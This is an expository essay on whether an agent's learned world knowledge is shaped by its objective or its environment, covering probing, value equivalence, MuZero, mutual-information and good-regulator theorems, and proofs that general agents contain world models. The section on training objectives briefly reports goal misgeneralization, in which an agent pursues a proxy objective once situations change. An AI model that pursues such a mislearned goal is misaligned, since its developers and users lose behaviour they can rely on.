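# Whether an agent's learned world knowledge depends on its objective or on its environment

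## What the question asks and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. An agent that learns will learn about some features of the world but not most others. Which features it learns about could depend on what its training rewards, what it tries to achieve, the surroundings it learns from, or how much it can store. Real systems rarely isolate one of these factors, because a developer who gives a model a new job usually changes its data and size too.

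A hypothetical case separates the effect of an agent's objective from the effect of its environment. Two agents work in the same harbour, one rewarded for every container it moves and the other for every fish it catches. Before training starts, the operator copies the container agent and places the copy in an inland rail yard, where it is also rewarded for every container it moves. All three agents are the same size and train for a year. Will the container agent in the harbour then share more knowledge with the fishing agent, which has the same environment, or with its copy, which has the same objective?

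Either pair could be expected to share more knowledge. The two harbour agents both have to cope with the tide, the swell and the ferry timetable, none of which exist in the rail yard. The two container agents both have to learn how a load swings on its cable and what happens to a stack with the heavy boxes on top. But the harbour agents may know rather different things about the tide. The container agent needs to know about it only because it lifts a ship's deck towards the crane, while the fishing agent needs to know about it because, say, the fish feed when the water rises. The two agents also see different parts of the harbour, since the fishing agent's reward draws it beyond the breakwater for the year and the container agent never leaves the quay.

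### Environment, policy and world model

The environment is everything outside the agent that determines what it observes and what its actions lead to. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the interaction between agent and environment as a loop. At each step, the environment is in some state s. The agent receives an observation, which may show only part of that state, and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed so far. A reward function assigns a number to each state or, in Zhu's version, to each pair of state and action. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, adjusts the policy to maximize the total of these numbers.

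Some systems do not act while they learn. A language model, for example, begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a fixed collection. Its environment is the process that produced the text: the writers, the things they wrote about, and whatever determined what got written down. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, similarly distinguish the world from the data. In their scheme, an observation function turns the world into the network's input. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the world consists of people with pens and paper, and the data are 28-by-28-pixel images. A network that learns only from the data cannot learn a fact that leaves no trace in them, whatever its objective.

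World knowledge is information about the environment held inside the agent, in whatever form. A world model is world knowledge that is sufficient to predict what follows from each action in each state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define it precisely as any estimate of the transition probabilities whose error stays below a fixed bound. A container agent that has learned that gusts make loads swing has world knowledge. It has a world model only if it knows enough to predict what will probably happen next for any crane position and lever movement.

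Other authors use "world model" more loosely. Li and colleagues require only that a network represent the current state of the world, not the effects of actions, while Zhu counts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. The same network can therefore have a world model under one paper's definition and lack one under another's, even when the facts about it are not in dispute. The difference between some knowledge and a full model also matters for the harbour. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) opens by saying that some tasks clearly do not need a full model of the world, though a wide variety of goals need some information about it.

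### Training objectives and goals

"Objective" can mean two things, and the difference affects the whole question. The training objective is the quantity that training improves, such as prediction accuracy or total reward. The goal is what the agent acts to bring about. Developers choose the training objective and hope the goal will match it.

An agent that performs well in training need not have learned the intended objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Under the general condition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every situation that training covers. An agent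 trained in such an environment may competently pursue the wrong objective once it meets a situation in which the two differ.

The training objective and the agent's goal differ mainly in when they select knowledge. The training objective selects it during training, while the parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how the network behaves, are changing. If a change to the parameters lets the container agent anticipate the tide, and the agent moves more containers as a result, training tends to preserve that change. The agent doesn't need to want anything for this to happen. A goal selects knowledge later, once the agent itself decides what to look up or where to explore.

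Suppose the container agent's goal has become an empty quay. During training every container stood on the quay, so clearing the quay earned the same reward as moving containers. After training, the operator gives the agent access to the port's records. With the quay already clear, an agent whose goal was to move containers would search for more of them in the sheds behind the quay. An agent whose goal is an empty quay would have no use for the sheds and might look up when the next ship is due. The two agents would leave training with the same knowledge but learn different things afterwards.

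The roles of the objective and the environment are easiest to separate in pretraining, where the model chooses none of its data and only the training objective can select what it learns from that data. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions determine what it observes next, so even a partly formed goal can influence the experience used in the rest of its training.

### Recoverable, decodable and used

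Researchers who report that an agent "knows" something may have tested whether an observer can recover the information from the agent's behaviour, whether an observer can decode it from the agent's internal activity, or whether the agent uses it.

An observer can recover an agent's world model from its behaviour, without looking inside the agent. Richens and colleagues give an agent either-or goals and watch which half it pursues. In the harbour, one could offer the container agent a reward either if the north crane jams at most twice in the next twenty lifts or if it jams more often, and have the agent commit to one option by its first move. A competent agent's choice indicates which outcome is likelier, and a series of such choices with different thresholds narrows down the probability of a jam. This works only if the observer knows the agent's goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the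 example of an agent choosing between two medical treatments, whose choice can reveal its picture of the world if the observer already knows its utility, meaning how much it values each outcome. There are theorems about which agents must reveal a whole world model under this kind of questioning, but Richens and colleagues note that theirs proves only that the policy encodes a model, and leaves open whether the agent uses that model to plan.

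Decoding usually uses a probe, a simple function (most often a linear one) that researchers train to predict some feature of the world from the network's internal activity. Li and colleagues build their definition on the probe. In their definition, α is the observation function, f₁ is the part of the network up to the layer under study, and φ is a simple description of the world, such as "the writer of this review is pleased". The layer contains a model of that feature if some simple function g satisfies g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w), at least approximately, for each state w of the world. The function g must be simple because a sufficiently complicated one could compute φ(w) by itself from whatever the layer had preserved of the input.

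Li and colleagues add two conditions that bear on the harbour question. The feature should not be readable from the raw input by an equally simple function, or the network has merely passed on what was already in its data. For example, counts of which words occur together contain a rough linear map of geography, so a map found inside a language model may owe little to anything the network did. The feature should also not be readable from the output, because then the task nearly forces the network to represent it. Something a probe finds may therefore be a trivial effect of the environment or of the objective, and a researcher who runs neither check cannot tell which.

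To show that a network uses the information it encodes, researchers have to intervene on its activity. An earlier team had found a single neuron that tracked the reviewer's mood in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Li and colleagues describe the experiment that established what the neuron did, in which the network wrote negative text when the neuron was held at zero and positive text when it was held at one. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) applies the same distinction between encoding and use to a network that predicts moves in a board game. A probe recovers the position of the pieces, and separate interventions on the activity shift the predicted moves in line with what would be legal on the altered board.

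Decoding and use do not always match this closely. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could easily decode the count from activity at the objects' positions, but replacing that activity no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes could decode little of the count, yet replacing the activity flipped the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activity into many separate features and ranked them by their weight in a probe and by their effect on the model's choice between "true" and "false". Many features with large weights in the probe had little effect on the choice, though a smaller set consistently influenced both.

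Decoding a model's internal activity can also give different results from observing its behaviour, even for plain facts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open-weight language models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and scored them in two ways, by the probabilities the model assigned and by a linear classifier applied to its internal activity. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, by a relative margin of 40% on average (57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The classifier was trained on other questions, so it is unlikely to have supplied the answers itself, but it may still use cues that don't affect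 the model's behaviour.

In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint (2021) tries to define knowledge by its use. His test is to move an agent without warning from its environment to a similar one, then compare its performance with what it would have achieved had it started there. The worse it does, the more it had come to know about the first environment. A self-driving go-kart that plans each turn from camera images fails when a right turn suddenly becomes a left turn. A go-kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall does no worse than before, even if it carries a hard drive full of sensor recordings, so the recordings do not count as knowledge. Moving the container agent to the rail yard after its year in the harbour would be the same test. Flint also gives a counterexample, in which a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coast but the ship sinks with the crew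 and map before anyone acts on it. It seems odd to deny that there was knowledge on board.

The state of the tide might be decodable from both the fishing agent and the container agent while only one of them acts on it. Whether they "know the same thing" then depends on whether we test for what can be decoded or for what the agent acts on.

### Abilities, domains and single facts

The answer also depends on how finely we divide knowledge. The broadest level is general abilities, such as estimating a quantity or planning several steps ahead. Domains, such as chemistry or maritime law, are narrower, and single facts are the narrowest. All three agents in the example might learn to plan, but only the two harbour agents might learn about tides, and only the container agent on the quay might learn that the north crane jams in frost.

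Knowledge of a single fact needs a separate definition, because an agent can answer correctly by luck or incorrectly due to clumsy wording. Gekhman and colleagues take a fact such as the capital of France, pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, and measure the share of pairs in which the model scores the correct answer higher. A model knows the fact perfectly if it ranks every pair correctly, however the question is phrased.

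Two models can match on a coarse measure of knowledge and still differ on a finer one. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 questions from 42 topics to 36 language models without access to search. General ability, taken from a separate index of ten tests, did not reliably predict the result, and models from three different laboratories led in the six broad domains. The main score is an imperfect measure of knowledge because it subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which favours models that decline to guess. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 36% of its answers correct, ahead of Grok 4 and GPT-5 with 39% each. The ranking is now out of date, and in October 2026 Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, removed questions that had become too easy. Grok 4 and GPT-5 knew about equally much, but they may not have answered the same questions correctly.

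### The opposed answers, and the limit on both

On one view the objective decides. In its strong form, an agent comes to know what serves its objective and nothing else, so the two container agents will match, and the one on the quay will learn nothing about fish however many swim beneath it. Zhu comes close to this in describing what models are for: a model of the atmosphere captures what matters to the forecast and may omit the rest. The strong view turns a sensible remark about how people build models into a law about what training produces. (The reward-is-enough hypothesis, on which maximising reward suffices to bring about knowledge and most other marks of intelligence, is a more ambitious relative.)

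The opposite view is that the environment determines what an agent learns. The same regularities help with almost any task in the harbour, so the two harbour agents will acquire the same knowledge. The essay *the it in ai models is the dataset* (2023) puts this most bluntly, claiming that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". It rules out architecture, optimiser and training settings as influences, on the evidence that image generators of quite different designs end up producing the same images. Those generators were all trained to imitate their data. The strong view goes further and claims that agents with different objectives would converge as well.

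The essay's claim assumes that the models have enough weights and training time. A model's capacity, the amount of information it can store, depends mainly on its number of weights. With unlimited capacity and time, the container agent could retain everything it observed in the harbour, including the fish, without reducing its reward. If it has room for only a few thousand facts, anything it keeps about fish displaces something about cranes, and which of the two adds more to its reward becomes very important. Very small agents with different objectives might also learn the same things, because they have room only for the regularities they meet every day.

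## What a single goal requires an agent to know

Mathematical results cover what an agent with one fixed goal can leave out of its model and how much information its policy must carry even if it has no explicit model.

### What planning needs from a model

An agent that plans uses its model to work out the value of each state, meaning the total reward it can expect from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. It usually begins with an arbitrary guess, v, at these values and then corrects it. The corrected value of a state is the reward the agent expects from its next action plus the discounted guess for whichever state comes next. This correction is the Bellman update. For a policy π it is

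T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

where E is an average over the actions a that π takes in state s and over the states s′ that may follow, each weighted by its transition probability P(s′ | s, a). The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts the future. Repeating the update brings the guesses closer and closer to the true values of the policy, whatever the first guess was.

The transition probabilities affect a Bellman update only through the average of v(s′), the value of the next state, so two models that give the same average are interchangeable in that update. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) uses this to define when a model is value equivalent to the environment: its Bellman updates must match the environment's for every policy in a chosen set and every function v in another.

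Their paper includes a three-state example that we can adapt to the harbour. Suppose the crane is either lifting, jammed or waiting for a lorry. Jams and waits end after one step, and the agent earns a reward of 1 each time the crane enters or stays in the lifting state. A jam then has the same value as a wait. The model needs the right probability that the crane will keep lifting, but it can split the remaining probability between jams and waits in any proportion. An agent could plan perfectly with a model that assigns jams zero probability.

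A model can drop features of the environment for the same reason. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, consider states with two parts, x and y, where the value of every policy depends only on x. A model can then give y any behaviour without making the plan worse. Their example of y is the background of an image. For the container agent, y would be the fish, as long as they never affect how many containers the agent can move. The model can't drop the tide, because the tide raises and lowers a ship's deck, which changes what the crane can do next.

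### Value equivalence against maximum likelihood

Developers more often train a model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed transitions as probable as possible, regardless of reward. This does no harm if the model has enough capacity to represent the environment perfectly, since a perfect model is also value equivalent, but it causes problems when the model is too small.

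Suppose the agent in the crane example can choose to lift fast or slowly. Its model has only one adjustable number per action, the probability of a jam, and must split the remaining probability equally between lifting and waiting. The table gives the probabilities of lifting, jamming and waiting at the next step, using the numbers from Grimm and colleagues' example.

| | Lift fast | Lift slowly |
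|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.4 |
| Maximum-likelihood model | 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.4 |
| Model trained for value equivalence | 0.5 / 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.4 |

Maximum likelihood training gets the probability of a jam right, but this leaves a probability of only 0.3 for lifting, so the agent wrongly chooses to lift slowly. Training for value equivalence brings the probability of lifting as close to 0.6 as the model allows, so the agent correctly lifts fast. This second model forecasts very poorly, because it assigns jams zero probability when they follow 40% of fast lifts.

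Grimm and colleagues compared the two methods in three small environments: a game of catching balls with a paddle, a grid of four rooms with one rewarded square, and a cart that has to balance a pole. They used each method to train models of varying capacity on data from a random policy, planned with each model, and scored the resulting policies in the real environment. In the catching game and the four rooms, the value-equivalent models led to better policies at every capacity they tried, and the advantage was especially clear for the most restricted models. Value equivalence also led to much better policies on the cart, where both models were neural networks.

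Both methods learned from the same kind of data, so the difference came from the training objective. But some of the tests favored value equivalence by giving it the true value functions of randomly generated policies, which an agent new to an environment would not have. Value equivalence still did better in other tests that used only functions the agent itself could represent.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, is the best-known system of this kind. It learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Its training compares the model's predictions with rewards, values and choices of action, and never requires the model to reproduce the next board or screen. In 2020 Grimm and colleagues interpreted MuZero as an application of value equivalence, though they called this a conjecture that ignored many details. A year later they showed that, under mild assumptions,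 MuZero's training minimizes an upper bound on a value-equivalence error. A change to MuZero based on this analysis brought a small but significant improvement on Atari. MuZero's success shows that a system can play very well without being required to model everything it sees. It doesn't show how much the system learns anyway, because a network can encode things its training doesn't require.

### How the adequate models narrow to one

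As the set of policies and functions grows, fewer models are value equivalent to the environment. A model that passes for a large set also passes for any smaller set inside it, while the true environment passes for all of them. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in the limit, only the true environment remains. This happens when the policies between them cover every action in every state, and when the functions are varied enough that adding multiples of them together can produce any function of the states. (If the agent's model is too limited to represent the true environment, no model remains.)

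For example, an environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 state-action pairs. Each pair has ten transition probabilities, which must sum to one, so nine are free and the environment has 360 free parameters. Once the policies cover all four actions, each independent function added to the set takes 40 off Grimm and colleagues' upper bound on the number of parameters still undetermined. The bound is zero with ten independent functions. A function that is a combination of earlier ones, such as one of them with every value doubled, adds no constraint on the model.

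A single goal does not require even a thorough planner to learn a complete model. The proof that a complete model is necessary depends on testing the model with arbitrary functions, including many that are not the value of any policy under the agent's reward. In their later paper, Grimm and colleagues require only that the model give the right final value for each policy, and many models can meet this requirement even when every possible policy is included. Any policy that is optimal in one of these models is also optimal in the real environment. The container agent could correctly evaluate every way of running the crane and still be wrong about the fish. Narrowing the adequate models to the complete one requires a wide range of independent value functions, such as an agent might face if it had to serve many different goals.

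### How much an optimal policy reveals

Even a value-equivalent model contains more information than an agent needs to act. It gives the value of each option, but the agent only needs to know which option is best. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, by Harwood, Faustino and Altair, measures only the information in that choice.

Suppose an observer knows an agent's reward function and knows that the environment has n states and m actions, but not what the actions do. The observer therefore starts with a uniform prior, treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. The theorem gives the amount of information the observer gains about the environment by learning which policy is optimal.

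Each policy here assigns one fixed action to each state, so with m actions available in each of n states, there are mⁿ policies. Turning this count into an amount of information requires showing that ties for the best policy hardly ever occur and that each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments.

The observer can ignore environments in which two policies tie, because these environments have zero volume. The difference in value between two policies is a smooth (specifically, analytic) function of the transition probabilities, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with zero volume. It can't be zero everywhere, because the two policies always have different values in some environment. For example, where the policies disagree, one policy's action might lead straight to the best-rewarded state while everything else leads to a random state.

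The argument for equal shares uses relabelling. If one policy is optimal in an environment, we can make any other policy optimal by swapping the effects of the two policies' actions in each state where they differ, because the other policy then does exactly what the first did before. Swapping again restores the original environment, so the environments favouring one policy match one to one with those favouring the other. Swapping also preserves volume, so the shares are equal.

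Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possibilities to 1/mⁿ of what they were, a gain of n log₂ m bits of information. The environment with 10 states and 4 actions has just over a million policies, so learning the optimal one provides 20 bits. The environment's transition probabilities have 360 free parameters, and writing them down even to the nearest hundredth would take well over a thousand bits.

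The figure is the same for any non-constant reward function on states. It is also the same whether the agent maximizes discounted reward, total reward over a fixed period (with a minor condition when that period is a single step) or long-run average reward. If the container agent and the fishing agent each met the theorem's conditions in the same harbour, their policies would carry the same amount of information about the harbour.

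### The same amount of information about different facts

Equal amounts of information need not be information about the same things. Whether they are depends on how many states the world has.

In a world with two states, A and B, and two actions, an agent with a higher reward for A needs to know which action in each state is more likely to lead to A. An agent with a higher reward for B needs to know which action is more likely to lead to B, which is the one less likely to lead to A, so the two agents use the same knowledge to choose opposite actions. Every reward function depends on the same two comparisons between actions, one in each state.

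A third state, C, breaks this symmetry. Suppose that in some state the two actions have the following chances of leading to each state:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Action 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

When agents look only one step ahead, an agent rewarded for reaching A needs to know that action 1 is better for A, and an agent rewarded for reaching B needs to know that action 2 is better for B. Each fact is one bit of information, and neither implies the other. What an observer can learn from an action also depends on the agent's goal. An agent rewarded for reaching C would also choose action 1, but from that choice an observer could infer that action 1 is better for C, and nothing definite about A.

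In general, an agent that values the next state at v(s′) prefers action 1 if

Σ [P(s′ | s, 1) − P(s′ | s, 2)] v(s′) > 0

where the sum runs over all the possible next states. With two states the differences in brackets are always some number and its negative, so a change of goal can at most reverse the answer. With three or more states, different goals weigh the differences in different proportions. An agent that values A at 1, B at a half and C at nothing would score both actions at 0.65. This is one of the ties that the theorem can ignore, since almost any change in the probabilities would break it.

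Under the theorem's uniform prior, knowing which action is better for A gives an agent little information about which is better for B. The three differences must add up to zero, so at least one is positive and at least one is negative. That leaves six possible patterns of signs, all equally likely by symmetry, and in four of them A and B favour different actions. Learning that action 1 is better for A therefore raises the probability that action 2 is better for B from one half to two thirds. This supplies about 0.08 of the one bit the B agent needs.

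### How far the result applies to real agents

The uniform prior is the assumption that matters most for the harbour question. Under it, an observer who learns what an action does in one state learns nothing about what any action does in another. But real environments have general laws, so what happens in one state is evidence about others. The same tide lifts every ship along the quay, and a gust that swings one load will swing the next.

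Suppose a trolley runs along ten berths and has two buttons, one for each direction. The observer doesn't know which button is which, but does know that the wiring is the same at every berth. The optimal policy then carries only one bit, because the right button at any berth reveals the wiring everywhere. If the observer didn't know that the wiring was the same, the theorem would give the policy 10 bits, one for each berth. The single bit is the same whichever berth the agent wants to reach. General laws can therefore reduce the information that an optimal policy carries while increasing the part of it that agents with different goals have in common. The facts about A and B are nearly independent only if the prior excludes such laws.

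Harwood and colleagues extend the theorem to other priors only if they stay the same when the actions are relabelled separately in each state. The trolley's prior doesn't meet this condition, since relabelling the buttons at one berth would break the common wiring. For priors in general, they show that the information in the policy is at most n log m.

The theorem also requires the policy to be strictly optimal, which gives rare states as much weight as common ones. Each state contributes log m bits, even if the agent reaches it once in ten years. A trained agent that acted at random in a rare state would lose almost no reward, so training would hardly push it to learn the right action there. The paper leaves open how much information a policy must carry if it is close to optimal.

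The theorem also assumes that agents see the whole state, have no memory and never choose at random. The container agent can't see the whole harbour at once, and may need to remember whether the water was rising an hour ago. The theorem doesn't cover rewards that depend on the agent's actions as well as on the state, such as a penalty for the fuel used in each lift.

n log m measures only what an observer can recover from the policy. A table with one action for each state carries the full 20 bits but can't predict anything. An agent with the same policy might also hold a detailed model that it never uses.

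### The good regulator theorem

An older theorem appears to be much stronger. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claim that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. They conclude that a brain, so far as it succeeds in regulating for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

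In their set-up, the state of the system and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. The best regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes the outcome's entropy. Suppose that in some state a regulator chooses at random between two actions that lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. If several actions would produce that outcome, choosing among them at random adds needless complexity, so the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state.

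That is all the theorem proves. Its "model" is any rule that assigns an action to each state, even if the action is always the same. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that it makes little sense to call such a regulator a model of anything. If we judged the container agent only by how predictable its hourly total is, it could lock the crane and move no containers in any weather. Its total would be perfectly predictable and its policy very simple, but it would need no information about the wind or the tide.

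Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, similarly argues that the definition is far too permissive, since it applies even to systems that use no internal model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, also object, noting that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their version of the theorem concerns how an observer can interpret a successful agent.

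The locked crane is consistent with the n log m result because the two theorems concern different kinds of knowledge. Conant and Ashby ask whether the regulator's action reflects the current state of the system. Harwood, Faustino and Altair ask what a policy reveals about how the environment works. Under their assumptions, even a policy that takes the same action in every state carries n log m bits about the environment, because an observer learns from it that this action is best in every state.

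In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) repairs Conant and Ashby's theorem with two changes. Their proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, whereas Wentworth gives it only some data about the state. He also replaces predictability with expected payoff as the regulator's goal. The best regulator without needless variation then behaves as if it worked out the probability of each possible state from the data and chose its action using only those probabilities. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood (2025) proves the corresponding result for predictability and stresses that both results describe the regulator's behaviour and leave its internal structure open.

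Wentworth's second step does require the regulator to contain a model. The regulator now receives data in two rounds, and it stores as little information from the first round as it can without making worse decisions after the second. The second round determines which task it faces. For any two different sets of probabilities over the system's states, at least one possible task must call for different decisions. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities given the first-round data.

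The harbour's container agent might read a weather report in the morning, keep a note of it, and learn only in the afternoon which job it has to do. If the possible jobs are varied enough, the shortest adequate note has to preserve everything the report implied about the afternoon's conditions. A single word is enough if the job is always to decide whether to lower the crane's boom in a gale.

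## How many goals, long horizons and changing conditions force a fuller model

An agent with one fixed goal can leave most of the world out of its model, but many agents have to pursue whatever goal they are given. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that does well at enough goals over enough steps must encode a close estimate of every transition probability in its environment.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other. It receives a goal instead of a reward function, and its policy determines each action based on that goal and everything that has happened so far.

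The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal combines several of these in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to compare the chance that the repair will fail with the chance that it won't find an engineer.

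The agent can be imperfect. Its failure rate, δ, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent on any goal up to depth n. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent would, so it achieves a goal at least 45% of the time if the best agent would achieve it half the time.

### How either-or goals reveal a probability

An observer can use the earlier either-or goal to find out how often the north crane jams on fast lifts. To meet the goal, the agent must either start by sounding its horn and then make 20 fast lifts with at most k jams, or start by flashing its lights and then make 20 fast lifts with more than k jams. The agent can't affect whether a fast lift jams, so its best option is to start with the signal for the likelier outcome.

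The observer repeats the question with larger values of k. "At most k jams" eventually becomes the more likely half, and an optimal agent switches to it when k reaches the median number of jams. If the crane jams on 30% of fast lifts, the chance of at most five jams in 20 is 42% and the chance of at most six is 61%, so the agent switches at six. It would switch at six for any jam probability between about 28% and 33%, so the observer gets a fairly good estimate of that probability. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 might pick the less likely half when the two are almost equal, but this widens the range by less than one percentage point at each end.

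Each lift adds two sub-goals, one for positioning the crane and lifting, and one for the outcome. The opening action adds one more, so a goal with 20 lifts has depth 41. A longer series of lifts allows a more precise estimate of the probability.

### How accurate the model has to be

For any transition probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can obtain an estimate P̂ from the policy alone, with an error of at most

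|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this bound for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1.

| Probability of a jam | Depth 51 (25 lifts) | Depth 501 (250 lifts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.007 |

The bound is often loose because it must hold for every probability and failure rate. For the crane that jams on 30% of lifts, it allows an error of about 0.11 after 20 lifts, several times the error in the example. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

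An agent that usually fails at very long tasks can need as accurate a model as one that rarely fails at shorter tasks. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent. But at depth 501, its bound for a probability of 0.5 is 0.1, slightly tighter than the bound for the much more reliable agent at depth 51.

The bound is much less demanding about rare events. At depth 51, the error bound for an event with a probability of 0.01 is 0.021, about twice the probability, so the agent need not know how rare the event is. In the crane example, when the question concerns 25 lifts, an optimal agent bets on no jams for any jam probability up to about 2.7%, so it makes the same choices whether the crane jams once in a hundred lifts or never. Bringing the bound down to a tenth of the probability would take goals about 22,000 sub-goals deep.

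Richens and colleagues present the theorem as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to it directly. They argue that an agent must learn a model to succeed at long and varied tasks, even if its designers never give it an explicit one.

### The experiment

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. Each agent estimated a model from its own data and planned with it. The recovery procedure was given only the agents' policies. It used simpler either-or goals than the proof did, such as a choice between one jam and three lifts in a row without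 a jam.

With a maximum goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. For the best-trained agents, increasing the maximum depth from 10 to 100 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.032, but increasing it to 600 cut the error only to 0.031. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own models, since testing deeper goals can't make the recovered probabilities more accurate than the model they are recovered from.

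Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem's bound was useless. Even so, the average error fell roughly as one over the square root of n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. The method seems to need only good average performance, at least in a small environment.

The experiment can't show that competence leads an agent to acquire a model, because these agents had one by design. It shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour when there is one to find. (Evidence from networks without a built-in model comes later, with the effects of training objectives.)

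### Agents that look one step ahead

Having many goals does not force an agent to learn a fuller model if all of them end after one step. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal it must achieve immediately after its first action. In an environment with 10 states, such a goal could specify any of about a thousand sets of states. Yet the agent's choices are consistent with any single transition probability having any value from 0 to 1.

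This agent only needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the result it wants. If it has to avoid a jam, it will lift slowly whenever slow lifts jam less often, whether slow and fast lifts jam 1% and 2% of the time or 98% and 99%. The longer goals require it to know more, because its opening action is only a bet on what a later action will do. Both sides of the bet concern the same fast lifts, so the agent has to judge how often those lifts jam, not just whether slow lifts jam less.

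The proof uses an environment where every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal. The result also holds without these ties, because we can blend any environment with one in which all actions are alike. Blending shrinks the differences between actions without reversing any, so the agent's choices stay the same even though the probabilities can move almost anywhere. The agent's choices still carry information about the environment, as the n log₂ m result implies, but only about which action is better.

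### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

An agent's environment can also change while its goal stays the same. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent adapts well to enough of these changes, it must have learned a causal model of whatever affects its utility.

A causal model is a set of variables with arrows from causes to their effects, and the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. An intervention changes one variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. A thermostat can't cope with an intervention on its wiring. *Math for AI safety* points out that if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep chilling a cold room. An agent that kept the room warm after any such rewiring would have to keep track of what each mechanism does.

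The theorem's interventions can fix, shift or flip a variable's value, or hide some of the agent's observations. An experimenter can also mix interventions, applying each with a certain probability. The experimenter tells the agent which intervention or mixture is in force, and the agent responds with a policy.

For example, suppose the container agent decides each morning whether to fit storm lashings. On a gusty day, fitting them is worth 5 and leaving them off is worth 0. On a calm day, leaving them off is worth 10 and fitting them is worth 7, because they slow the work. The agent should therefore fit the lashings if the probability of gusts is above 3/8. In a simulator of the harbour, the experimenter brings in a storm front with probability α and otherwise suppresses all gusts. If the agent starts fitting lashings when α passes 1/2, then half the probability of gusts in a storm front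 equals 3/8, so gusts have a probability of 3/4 in a storm front.

Richens and Everitt show that repeating this for different mixtures recovers the whole causal model of the variables that affect utility, directly or indirectly. If the agent is optimal under every intervention, the recovered model is exact. If it falls slightly short of the best possible utility, the errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the method may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find good policies under these interventions.

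The theorem holds for almost all environments, with finely tuned exceptions. For example, suppose a variable changes how widely the wind speed varies but not its average, and the agent's expected utility depends only on the average. The agent never has to respond to that variable, so its behaviour reveals nothing about it.

A more important restriction is that the agent's decision must not change the variables that its utility depends on. This holds for a forecaster, or an agent that fits lashings, but not for one that moves containers. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, report that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do change those variables. The recovery method also assumes unlimited, exact access to the agent's policy. *Math for AI safety* poses the open problem of how many experiments an observer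 would need if each showed only a single action.

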